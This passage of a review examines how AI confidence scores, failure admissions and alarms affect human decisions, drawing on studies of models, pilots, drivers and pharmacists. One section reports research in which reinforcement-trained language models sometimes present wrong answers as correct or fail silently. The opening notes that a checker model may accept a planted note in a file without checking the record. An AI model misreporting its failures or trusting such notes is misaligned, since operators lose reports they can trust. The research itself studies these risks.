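A model that checks the benefits tool could fail in the same way. If the file contains a note that the tax authority has confirmed the applicant's income, the checker may accept the note without opening the record. Liu and Gao studied only isolated pieces of code, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

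A model's good explanation of an error after the fact does not show that it could have found the error beforehand. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. After being told the correct matches, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. When it had no information about the source of the answers, it had been the least accurate of the six models (23% of its matches were right) and the most confident (88% on average). The test used only three texts, so it cannot show how common this is.

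### Saying that an attempt failed

Failure disclosure is a model's statement that its own attempt at a task failed. Feng and colleagues studied it with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. A computer can check any answer exactly, so it is clear which attempts failed.

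The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues first trained it on examples that included admissions of failure. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many puzzles and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so an honest admission of failure earned nothing extra.

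Researchers repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times, changing only the random elements, such as the order of the puzzles. The resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles, but disclosed between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. In the other failures, the model either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

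Reinforcement learning made the admissions unpredictable but did not consistently suppress them. The average disclosure rate was 62.8% after training, compared with 67.7% before, and half of the 20 trained models disclosed more than the starting model. For an operator, the disclosure rate is the share of errors that get flagged. In the previous section's example, a flag with no false alarms had to mark 43% of errors to be useful, and the same training procedure produced some models above that threshold and some below it.

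Other models also varied widely, as the table shows.

| Model | Retrainings | Failures disclosed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instructed to report failures | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |

The disclosure rates for the largest model come from a cautious automatic detector. Adjusting them based on a blind reading of the answers gives a range of 17% to 100%. The model's success rate also varied more, so the contrast between solving and disclosing is less clear for it.

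Very small causes could produce these differences. Computers round long decimals, so adding them in a different order slightly changes the result. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the hardware grouped its calculations, disclosure rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another test, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices. The ten resulting models had disclosure rates between 11.2% and 88.0%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

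A model can fail to admit an error at several stages. It has to check its answer, use the evidence that the answer is wrong, reach a point where a report could begin, and then start and finish the report. In Countdown, models nearly always reached a point where they could have reported a failure, but differed greatly in whether they did. Inserting the blank line that had come before admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was incorrect did not make admissions more consistent, but supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect.

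A silent model may never have recognised its error, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not establish that the models knew they had failed and kept quiet. The stage at which models fell short also depended on the task. In a grid puzzle, they largely failed to check their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether admitting failure was a special case. They trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. Like the phrase without a rule, admissions seem to vary because the reward doesn't determine when they appear.

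One remedy is to reward admissions directly. This can work if the developer can score them reliably, but training cannot reward a behaviour the model no longer produces. Feng and colleagues focused on an alternative called reference anchoring, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. They applied the penalty only to failed attempts in the correct format.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of the disclosure rate across runs from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9. It also lowered the share of puzzles solved by roughly six points. Part of the improvement in consistency came from slower learning, since models that had learned less had also drifted less. However, unanchored models with the same success rate had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so slower learning doesn't explain the whole improvement. On a second task, finding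 the shortest path through a network, anchoring made disclosure much steadier but lowered the success rate by about eight points.

This drawback may be hard to avoid, because most of the benefit came from anchoring the model's reasoning during failed attempts, which is also where it learns to solve the puzzles. Anchoring only the few words around the report had no detectable effect, although the penalty there may have been too weak.

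A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave a better result. Across 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, and the success rate rose by about seven points. False claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent failures from 21% to 2%. About one failure in seven was still presented as a success, the kind an operator is least likely to question. Feng and colleagues tested this model on only one task, so they do not claim that anchoring has no drawbacks in larger models.

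Anchoring preserves the starting model's behavior. It made disclosure more consistent in every setting but did not raise average disclosure in the smaller model. A developer who starts with a model that rarely admits failure would get a model that also rarely admits it, with less variation.

These results matter for an organisation that updates its software. Suppose the benefits office finds in a test that an agent reports 90% of its failed searches. The developer then retrains the agent, and the new version completes as many forms but reports only 30% of its failed searches. Counting completed forms would not reveal the change, and officers who had learned to expect a warning would take its absence as a sign that the search had succeeded.

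How often this happens with commercial agents is unknown. The main experiments used models far smaller than those companies deploy, and small tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same large spread. The puzzles were also unusually easy to check. An agent that mistakenly enters last year's income on a form may have no target number to compare it with, so it might not notice the error, let alone admit it.

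## Simulator studies of alarms and confidence displays

Warnings from language models are often wrong or missing, so they are a poor test of how much an accurate warning would help. In a simulator, researchers can make the machine's warnings as accurate as they like. They can also make participants divide their attention between the warnings and another task, such as flying, driving or tracking a target.

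In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall (a sudden loss of lift). Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

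The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the aid was 70% reliable overall and that pilots who knew only this figure made about twice as many errors. Those pilots also followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially when busy.

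At 70% reliability, about eight recommendations in 28 approaches would be wrong, but a pilot can't tell which ones from that figure alone. Skitka's "Verify" prompt failed for much the same reason. The updated display gave pilots a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others.

The display also showed the aid's confidence on the previous few approaches, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the current reading from the benefit of the recent history. The confidence information was also accurate by design, and the small Gemma model that gave near-maximum confidence for almost every trivia answer could not have supplied it.

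All of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had the aid, so their results don't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, included that comparison. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display, which shows the situation, and nine had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially when they used command displays. Inaccurate information therefore does harm that a confidence display might prevent, but nobody has compared all these conditions in one experiment.

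The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. According to Price, every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took the equal result as a sign that the confidence display did not demand extra attention. Price objects that when everyone misses the failure, the result can't show whether the display made detection worse. This objection seems right.

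Price then tested confidence displays on people choosing a prescription drug plan with a program that recommended one. People who saw the program's confidence did no better than people who didn't, and trusted its advice about as much. One possible reason is that comparing many plans takes more mental effort than people can spare, and a confidence figure doesn't reduce that effort. By contrast, a pilot who doubts the icing aid can try another response and see whether the aircraft recovers.

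### Compliance and reliance

The icing aid offered advice about a problem the pilot already faced. Many other warning systems stay silent until they detect something, and the operator has to interpret the silence as well as the alarm. Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means acting as if all is well when the alarm is silent.

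In theory, false alarms should make operators less likely to respond when an alarm sounds (compliance), and misses should make them less likely to assume all is well when it is silent (reliance). If an alarm never misses a fault, operators can trust its silence, however many false alarms it gives.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and decide whether it was outside a safe range, which changed on every trial. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials.

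One group of students had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. The table shows how often the students' answers agreed with the alarm.

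| Alarm | When it sounded correctly | When it sounded falsely | When it was correctly silent | When it missed a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Students with Dixon's miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed, compared with about 59% for Skitka's aided students. The two studies used different tasks. Skitka's aid also rarely missed events, whereas Dixon's alarm missed four in every five failures, so students had little reason to assume all was well when it was silent. Omission errors may therefore occur mostly with alarms that rarely miss failures.

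This vigilance hurt performance on the joystick task, where both groups with unreliable alarms did worse than students with no alarm. The average tracking error was 182 with the alarm prone to misses and 243 with the alarm prone to false alarms, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two unreliable alarms could have been due to chance.

The false alarms impaired the students' reading of the gauge more than the misses did. Students whose alarm caught every failure but also gave false alarms had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.04 in telling failures from normal readings, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone alarm and 3.03 for students with no alarm.

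The joystick result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking before any alarm sounded or failure occurred. Students whose alarm never missed a failure did not need to watch the gauge then, yet their tracking suffered. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

Another possible explanation is that students watched the gauge early to prepare for judging an alarm they expected, rather than because they distrusted the silence. This alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. The researchers found the same pattern in trials where the alarm stayed silent, but this does not rule out the explanation, because students could not know at the start which trials those would be.

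In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, participants flew a simulated drone with aids that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

More recent evidence supports the original theory. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and found that people followed alarms without checking them more often when a larger share of the alarms were true, and accepted silence without checking more often when a larger share of the silences were correct. In a further experiment with 125 participants, people adjusted these two responses independently. The disagreement with Dixon and colleagues remains unresolved, but false alarms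 clearly affect how people respond to alarms, and misses affect how they respond to silence.

### The evidence for a cry-wolf effect

A cry-wolf effect occurs when repeated false alarms make people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, a problem similar to alarm fatigue in hospital staff. The students in Dixon's study showed little sign of ignoring alarms. They responded to 93% of the true alarms, although 44% of the alarms they heard were false. They could check the gauge before answering, and their more obvious mistake was accepting about a third of the false alarms.

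*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) looked for the effect in student pilots. They did a joystick task that stood in for flying while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alert warned them if another aircraft was likely to come within three miles. Twelve pilots used an alert that made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters. Another twelve used a more sensitive alert, which made 16 false alarms and four misses.

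Pilots with the more sensitive alert responded more slowly in some conditions, as a cry-wolf effect would predict, but not overall. They were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their joystick control was also better. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how an encounter developed, but they admit that much of the gain in accuracy is unexplained. They argue that joystick control was better because an alert with fewer misses let pilots spend less time watching the traffic.

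These results favour a sensitive alert, as did the earlier calculation in which the strictest threshold left the most errors. But the experiment is a weak test of whether false alarms lead operators to ignore alerts, because even the more sensitive alert was right 72% of the time it sounded, compared with 78% for the other. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their conclusion to systems in which most alerts are false, such as some used in air traffic control.

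The improvement in joystick control is also uncertain. In a dissertation reporting four experiments with this kind of traffic display, Colcombe concludes the opposite, that aids with more false alarms worsened tracking and working memory. Fewer misses free the operator's attention, but more alarms interrupt it, and which effect is stronger evidently varies.

A driving experiment suggests that the reason for an alarm can matter as much as its error rate. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, studied 64 drivers in a simulator. Sixteen had no collision warning system, and another 16 had one that sounded only for the five events that required them to act. For the remaining 32, the system also sounded on 12 other occasions, so only 29% of its alarms were needed.

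Half of these 32 drivers heard the extra alarms at random. The other half heard them after a visible event, such as a car parking, that turned out not to require action. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings. Alarms with a visible cause encouraged both, even though the two systems had the same precision.

Drivers who could see what had triggered an unnecessary alarm could learn how the system worked. The same may be true of flags on AI outputs. If a tool flags its recommendation on a benefits application and the recommendation proves correct, a flag showing only "low confidence" would look like a mistake. If the flag points to an income that varies from month to month, the officer can see why the tool raised it.

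Lees and Lee's drivers were steering throughout. In a car that steers itself, by contrast, a driver who receives a takeover request (a signal to resume control) may first have to look up from a phone and work out where the other cars are. Response time alone would be a poor measure of how well such a request works, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and then steer badly. A display of the car's uncertainty could give the driver time to prepare, but the icing results cannot establish that, since those pilots were already flying the aircraft.

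### Alarms that grade their certainty

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether a danger is nearly certain or only slightly possible. A likelihood alarm adds at least one intermediate warning level, such as an amber light for a possible problem and a red light for a probable one. This is meant to let operators finish their current task before investigating an amber light, while still responding to a red one immediately.

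In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people track a target while deciding whether sets of four numbers indicated a signal. They concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention and make better decisions, without necessarily adding to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarms in this experiment improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult, but did not affect the tracking itself.

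Wickens and Colcombe expected a larger benefit in their own experiments, where every pilot used both a two-level and a three-level alert. The three-level version added an amber border, or a voice saying "traffic traffic", for aircraft on the edge of the three-mile limit. It did not generally improve performance on either task. With the less sensitive alert, the third level increased tracking error by about 7%, mostly when the alert was a colour rather than a voice. It also sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when tracking was hard. With the more sensitive alert, it reduced the pilots' accuracy when tracking was hard.

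This is inconsistent with Sorkin's result, in which likelihood alarms helped most when the tracking task was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe may have found so little benefit because of the alerts themselves. The table, calculated from their published counts, shows how often each signal accompanied a real conflict.

| Alert | Full alert | Middle level | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive, two levels | 78% | – | 29% |
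| Less sensitive, three levels | 81% | 48% | 28% |
| More sensitive, two levels | 72% | – | 18% |
| More sensitive, three levels | 71% | 50% | 14% |

The third alert level barely changed how reliably a full alert indicated a conflict or silence indicated that there was none. It mainly created a group of cases in which a conflict was about as likely as not, and these were also the hardest cases for pilots to judge by eye. The added level therefore gave pilots little more help in deciding, even though they had another signal to interpret.

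A developer could choose levels that differ more. In the earlier example with 1,000 recommendations, combining the strict and middle thresholds would give 58 strong flags, 69% of them true, and 102 weak flags, 29% of them true. An operator with time to check only 60 files could start with the strong flags.

Schuler tested a simpler kind of likelihood information by telling some participants beforehand how often the alarms would be right. The others had to find out from experience. The informed participants adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster, because everyone could learn the alarms' accuracy from the feedback after each trial. McGuirl and Sarter's updated display was more useful because, unlike an average, it distinguished between cases.

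### What continuous tasks reveal

Most of the experiments with doctors and annotators described earlier recorded one decision at a time. If Dixon and colleagues had done the same, they would have reported that students with the miss-prone alarm caught nearly every failure it missed, but not that these students did worse on the joystick task. Schuler's participants made the opposite trade, accepting less accurate detection so that they could give more attention to tracking. An organisation that adds flags to a busy job should therefore also measure how well people do the rest of the job.

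Continuous tasks also let people recover from a mistake. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could follow bad advice, notice that the aircraft was not responding as it should, and try something else. A radiologist who chooses a category for a mammogram gets no such feedback from the image.

Single-question experiments show how advice affected a particular decision better than simulator studies do, because participants answer before seeing the advice. When a pilot responds wrongly after wrong advice, nobody knows whether that pilot would have made the same mistake alone, and a comparison group can show only the average effect. Researchers can also easily put questions to thousands of people, as Beck and colleagues did, whereas Dixon and colleagues had about eight students in each group.

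Simulator studies also have unrealistic error rates. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots met a conflict about every 20 seconds, and Lees and Lee's drivers could hear 17 alarms in one drive. In a road test that Lees and Lee cite, cars issued about one collision warning every 100 miles, which gives drivers little chance to learn when to believe the warnings.

The difference in feedback is probably the greatest obstacle to applying these results to office work. Dixon's students saw a green or red screen after every trial, showing whether they had answered correctly, so they learned about misses as readily as false alarms. A benefits officer who investigates flagged files will soon discover that many flags are false, but will rarely hear about an unflagged file that was wrong. The officer would then have reason to take flags less seriously, but no comparable reason to become more suspicious of unflagged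 files.

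## Experiments with numerical confidence scores

The office equivalent of the icing aid's confidence display is a number or small chart beside each output. For example, the benefits tool might recommend refusing an application and show 62% confidence.

A score like this can improve decisions in two ways. A low score can prompt the officer to look again and overrule a wrong recommendation, and a high score can keep the officer from overruling a correct one. Both require the officer to rely on the tool more when the score is higher, but doing so doesn't guarantee better decisions. If officers decide for themselves whenever the tool's confidence is 62%, and that score is accurate, they do better than the tool only if they are right on more than 62% of those files.

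### Confidence scores and joint accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked participants to predict from census records whether someone had a high income, with advice from an AI. Showing the AI's confidence scores changed how much participants relied on it, but the scores alone did not make joint decisions more accurate. According to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, participants were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as showing that one factor in accuracy is whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks to make up for its errors.

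Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find an improvement. They preregistered two experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first, 445 people each judged 40 cases drawn from census records, credit records or student records. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of its uncertainty. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

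The group with the chart was the most accurate, but its lead over the group with the prediction alone barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Judging by the published test statistics, adding the chart helped about a quarter as much as adding the AI's prediction. People with the chart took no longer to decide, and their confidence in their answers better predicted whether they were right.

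Zhang and colleagues found no such gain, but a lack of extra knowledge can't explain this, because Marusich's participants also had the same information as the AI. Marusich and colleagues emphasise the quality of their uncertainty estimates. They ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case to see how much its prediction varied, then used the Brier score to compare the results with the correct answers. Low Brier scores were associated with correct predictions. This is a weak check of the estimates, because any yes-or-no prediction on the correct side of 50% has a Brier score below 0.25, however badly calibrated the model is.

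The two findings may be closer than they look. A gain as small as the one in 2023 is easy to miss in another sample. The gain also may not have come from people catching the AI's mistakes. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone, and 7 of the 148 who also saw the chart, were more accurate than the AI. Nearly everyone could have done at least as well by copying it, so the chart may have helped by making people less likely to override correct predictions. Separate results for correct and incorrect predictions would settle the question, but Marusich and colleagues do not report them.

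Their second experiment, with 600 people, compared four displays. Some showed a single estimate and others a range, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four, which suggests that a designer can choose the simplest chart. Since every participant saw some measure of uncertainty, the experiment adds no evidence that showing it helps.

### Scores that are wrong

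Fregosi and colleagues studied misleading confidence in an experiment presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and answered again. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers avoided percentages because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% counts as high. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had answered only 26% correctly.

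On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers. On seven other puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could be chance.

Fregosi and colleagues call these two sets of answers calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many answers, not of each one. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and this experiment would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The experiment compares puzzles on which the label happened to help with puzzles on which it misled. Nobody received the advice without a label, so some of the 20 points must reflect the value of the advice itself. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which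 everyone solved in the same order.

The results are better evidence of how much the confidence label influenced people. Among participants who started with a wrong answer, most kept it when correct advice came with low confidence, and most switched when the confidence was high. More people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice when that advice came with high confidence, although most still kept their answer. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

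A more common fault in real systems is confidence that is consistently too high, and correcting it may barely affect what people do. Nizri and colleagues trained neural networks to predict rain and loan repayment, then showed some people the raw probabilities and others calibrated ones. Calibration cut the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from about nine percentage points to less than one for rain, and from about six to less than one for loans. In the rain task, 150 people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and in the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each loan. Calibration made no clear difference to people's trust in the system or to how closely their ratings followed its predictions. However, the study compared five versions of the scores, so each version had only 30 or 35 participants.

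One likely reason is that the calibration method never reverses the order of two cases. If Tuesday had a higher forecast chance of rain than Wednesday before calibration, its chance will be at least as high as Wednesday's afterwards. Someone who cancels plans on the days with the highest chance of rain will therefore make much the same choices.

A different adjustment did affect behaviour. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used its standard formula,

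*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where *p* is the stated probability, *w*(*p*) is the probability that people perceive, and γ sets the size of the distortion. With their value of γ, 0.71, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79%. A designer who wanted people to perceive 80% would therefore have to show about 91%. When Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated probabilities in roughly this way, people's ratings followed the predictions more closely in both tasks.

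Nizri and colleagues do not report whether participants approved more of the loans that borrowers went on to repay, so this result doesn't show that people decided better. Spreading the probabilities further apart can also raise their correlation with people's ratings even if people respond to each number as before. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy. But people may come to discount the exaggeration. Agarwal and colleagues assumed they would, and calculated that exaggerating would then slightly reduce accuracy.

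### Learning to correct a biased score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to make such corrections. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score over 50 trials.

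| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for scores that were too high or too low within a few minutes. Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with the equation

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *k* log[*c* / (1 − *c*)],

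where *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that the person infers from it. The number *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *k* represents how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the result was. Among people who saw inflated scores, average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while *k* rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. With these averages, someone who saw a stated confidence of 60% would have inferred a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, and only about 32% by the end.

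Reversed scores were much harder to use. In that group, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Their average *k* ended near zero, which means they had learned to ignore the score but not to invert it.

These results suggest that good discrimination matters more than good calibration when people get prompt feedback. But Li and Steyvers made discrimination unusually easy. Their settings imply an AUROC of about 0.998, whereas ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for mathematical conjectures reached 0.714. Practice can't help much with a model that reports nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers. A benefits officer, who seldom finds out which decisions were wrong, would also have trouble learning to correct for poor calibration.

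### Effects on people's own confidence

To weigh a score properly, operators also need a realistic estimate of how often they are right themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Jingshu Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this estimate can drift towards the machine's confidence. (ZhaoBin Li, who ran the experiment with dots, is a different researcher.) 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, working alone in the first and last rounds and with an AI in the middle one. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

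Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's 80.4% in the middle round and stayed closer in the last, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy, about 64% on their own, did not improve. Most participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their overconfidence worse. In the first round, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship had disappeared by the later rounds. When participants learned after every question whether they had been right, their confidence shifted less towards the AI's, and the shift was no longer clear in the last round.

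Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so practice, or merely working with a partner, could have changed people's ratings. Li and colleagues point out that some people whose ratings started above the AI's lowered them. This only modestly supports their explanation, because people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give ratings closer to average in the next anyway.

If the drift is real, it undermines the common proposal to let either the person or the machine decide, depending on which is more confident. Li and colleagues used this rule with a third of their participants. Joint decisions were less accurate when the participant's confidence was poorly calibrated, with a correlation of −0.43 between calibration error and accuracy. Marusich and colleagues observed better-calibrated confidence, but they asked people how sure they were after showing them the AI's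 prediction, whereas Li and colleagues asked before showing it, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Quiz teams that mostly ignored the scores

The people in these studies were mostly amateurs at their tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments where AI agents joined the human teams. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

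The confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this improvement. They did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers. A researcher who watched recordings noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Agreement between AI answers accounted for 54.8%, the players' own knowledge for 35%, and confidence for only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, although this figure must come from few cases.

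Teams had reason to disregard the scores. Different developers had built the 16 agents, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already thought of nitrogen and kept that answer.

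Players relied on each agent's record instead. In another part of the game, agents could answer without consulting the team, and a wrong answer lost points. Teams could prevent this by muting an agent, and the agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents active. One agent lost its team's trust by answering "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

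Agreement was a more useful signal than confidence, but it could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Because this was a tournament rather than a controlled experiment, the scores may also have influenced players who never mentioned them. A trial that randomly hid the scores from some teams could measure that influence.

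### Pharmacists checking pills

Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested a confidence display with 30 licensed pharmacists in a trial published in 2025 as *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles with an AI aid and 100 without. The aid showed whether the pills matched on four features, such as shape and colour, and recommended accepting the bottle if all four matched. For half the pharmacists, it also showed a histogram of 50 probability estimates, which were tightly grouped when the model's confidence was high and spread out when it was low.

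The researchers chose images so that 24 of the 100 bottles contained the wrong pills and the aid made 18 mistakes. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. The figures for pharmacists working alone vary only with whether the bottle was correctly filled, because those pharmacists received no advice.

| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles | Alone | AI, no histogram | AI with histogram |
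|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| **All bottles** | **100** | **91.3%** | **94.2%** | **93.1%** |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong pills, but a difference of two decisions is too small to support this. The 15 pharmacists in each group each saw two bottles for which the AI gave such advice, and they correctly rejected 25 of 30 (83.3%) with the histogram and 23 of 30 (76.7%) without it. There is more evidence that the histogram helped pharmacists act on correct warnings, since they rejected 96.1% of the wrong pills that the AI had also rejected, compared with 91.8% without it.

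The histogram also led to unnecessary double checks. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram still rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those without. Across all 100 bottles, pharmacists with the histogram accepted on average about one fewer bottle of wrong pills and rejected about two more correct bottles. Lester and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because a wrong drug can seriously harm a patient, while a second check takes only a little time.

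The trade-off would be less favourable in a real pharmacy, where far fewer than 24% of bottles contain the wrong pills. If the figure was 1.5% and both groups behaved as they did in the trial, pharmacists with the histogram would reject more than 40 additional correct bottles for each additional bottle of wrong pills they caught. That number would probably be higher still with ordinary images, on which the model is right about 98% of the time. The model would raise fewer false alarms, and false alarms were the only cases in which pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer correct bottles than those without it.

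Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster than those without it. When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, for example, they took 5.4 seconds instead of 6.3. But they were younger on average (36 versus 43), so the histogram may not be the reason.

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analysed trust in the same experiment. After each bottle, pharmacists learned whether they had decided correctly and rated their trust in the AI. By the end, those with the histogram trusted the AI more. Kim and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but that figure matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

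Trust also rose more in the histogram group when the AI correctly approved a bottle, and fell more when it wrongly approved one. In both groups, an error reduced trust more than a correct recommendation increased it. The histogram group ended with higher trust in the AI but overruled its correct approvals more often.

### Who could improve on the machine's answer

Only three of the studies (Zhang, Marusich and Lester) compared the same kind of advice with and without a measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, and Marusich and colleagues found a small one. The pharmacists in Lester's study were slightly less accurate overall when they saw the histogram. The table compares what people in each study could contribute.

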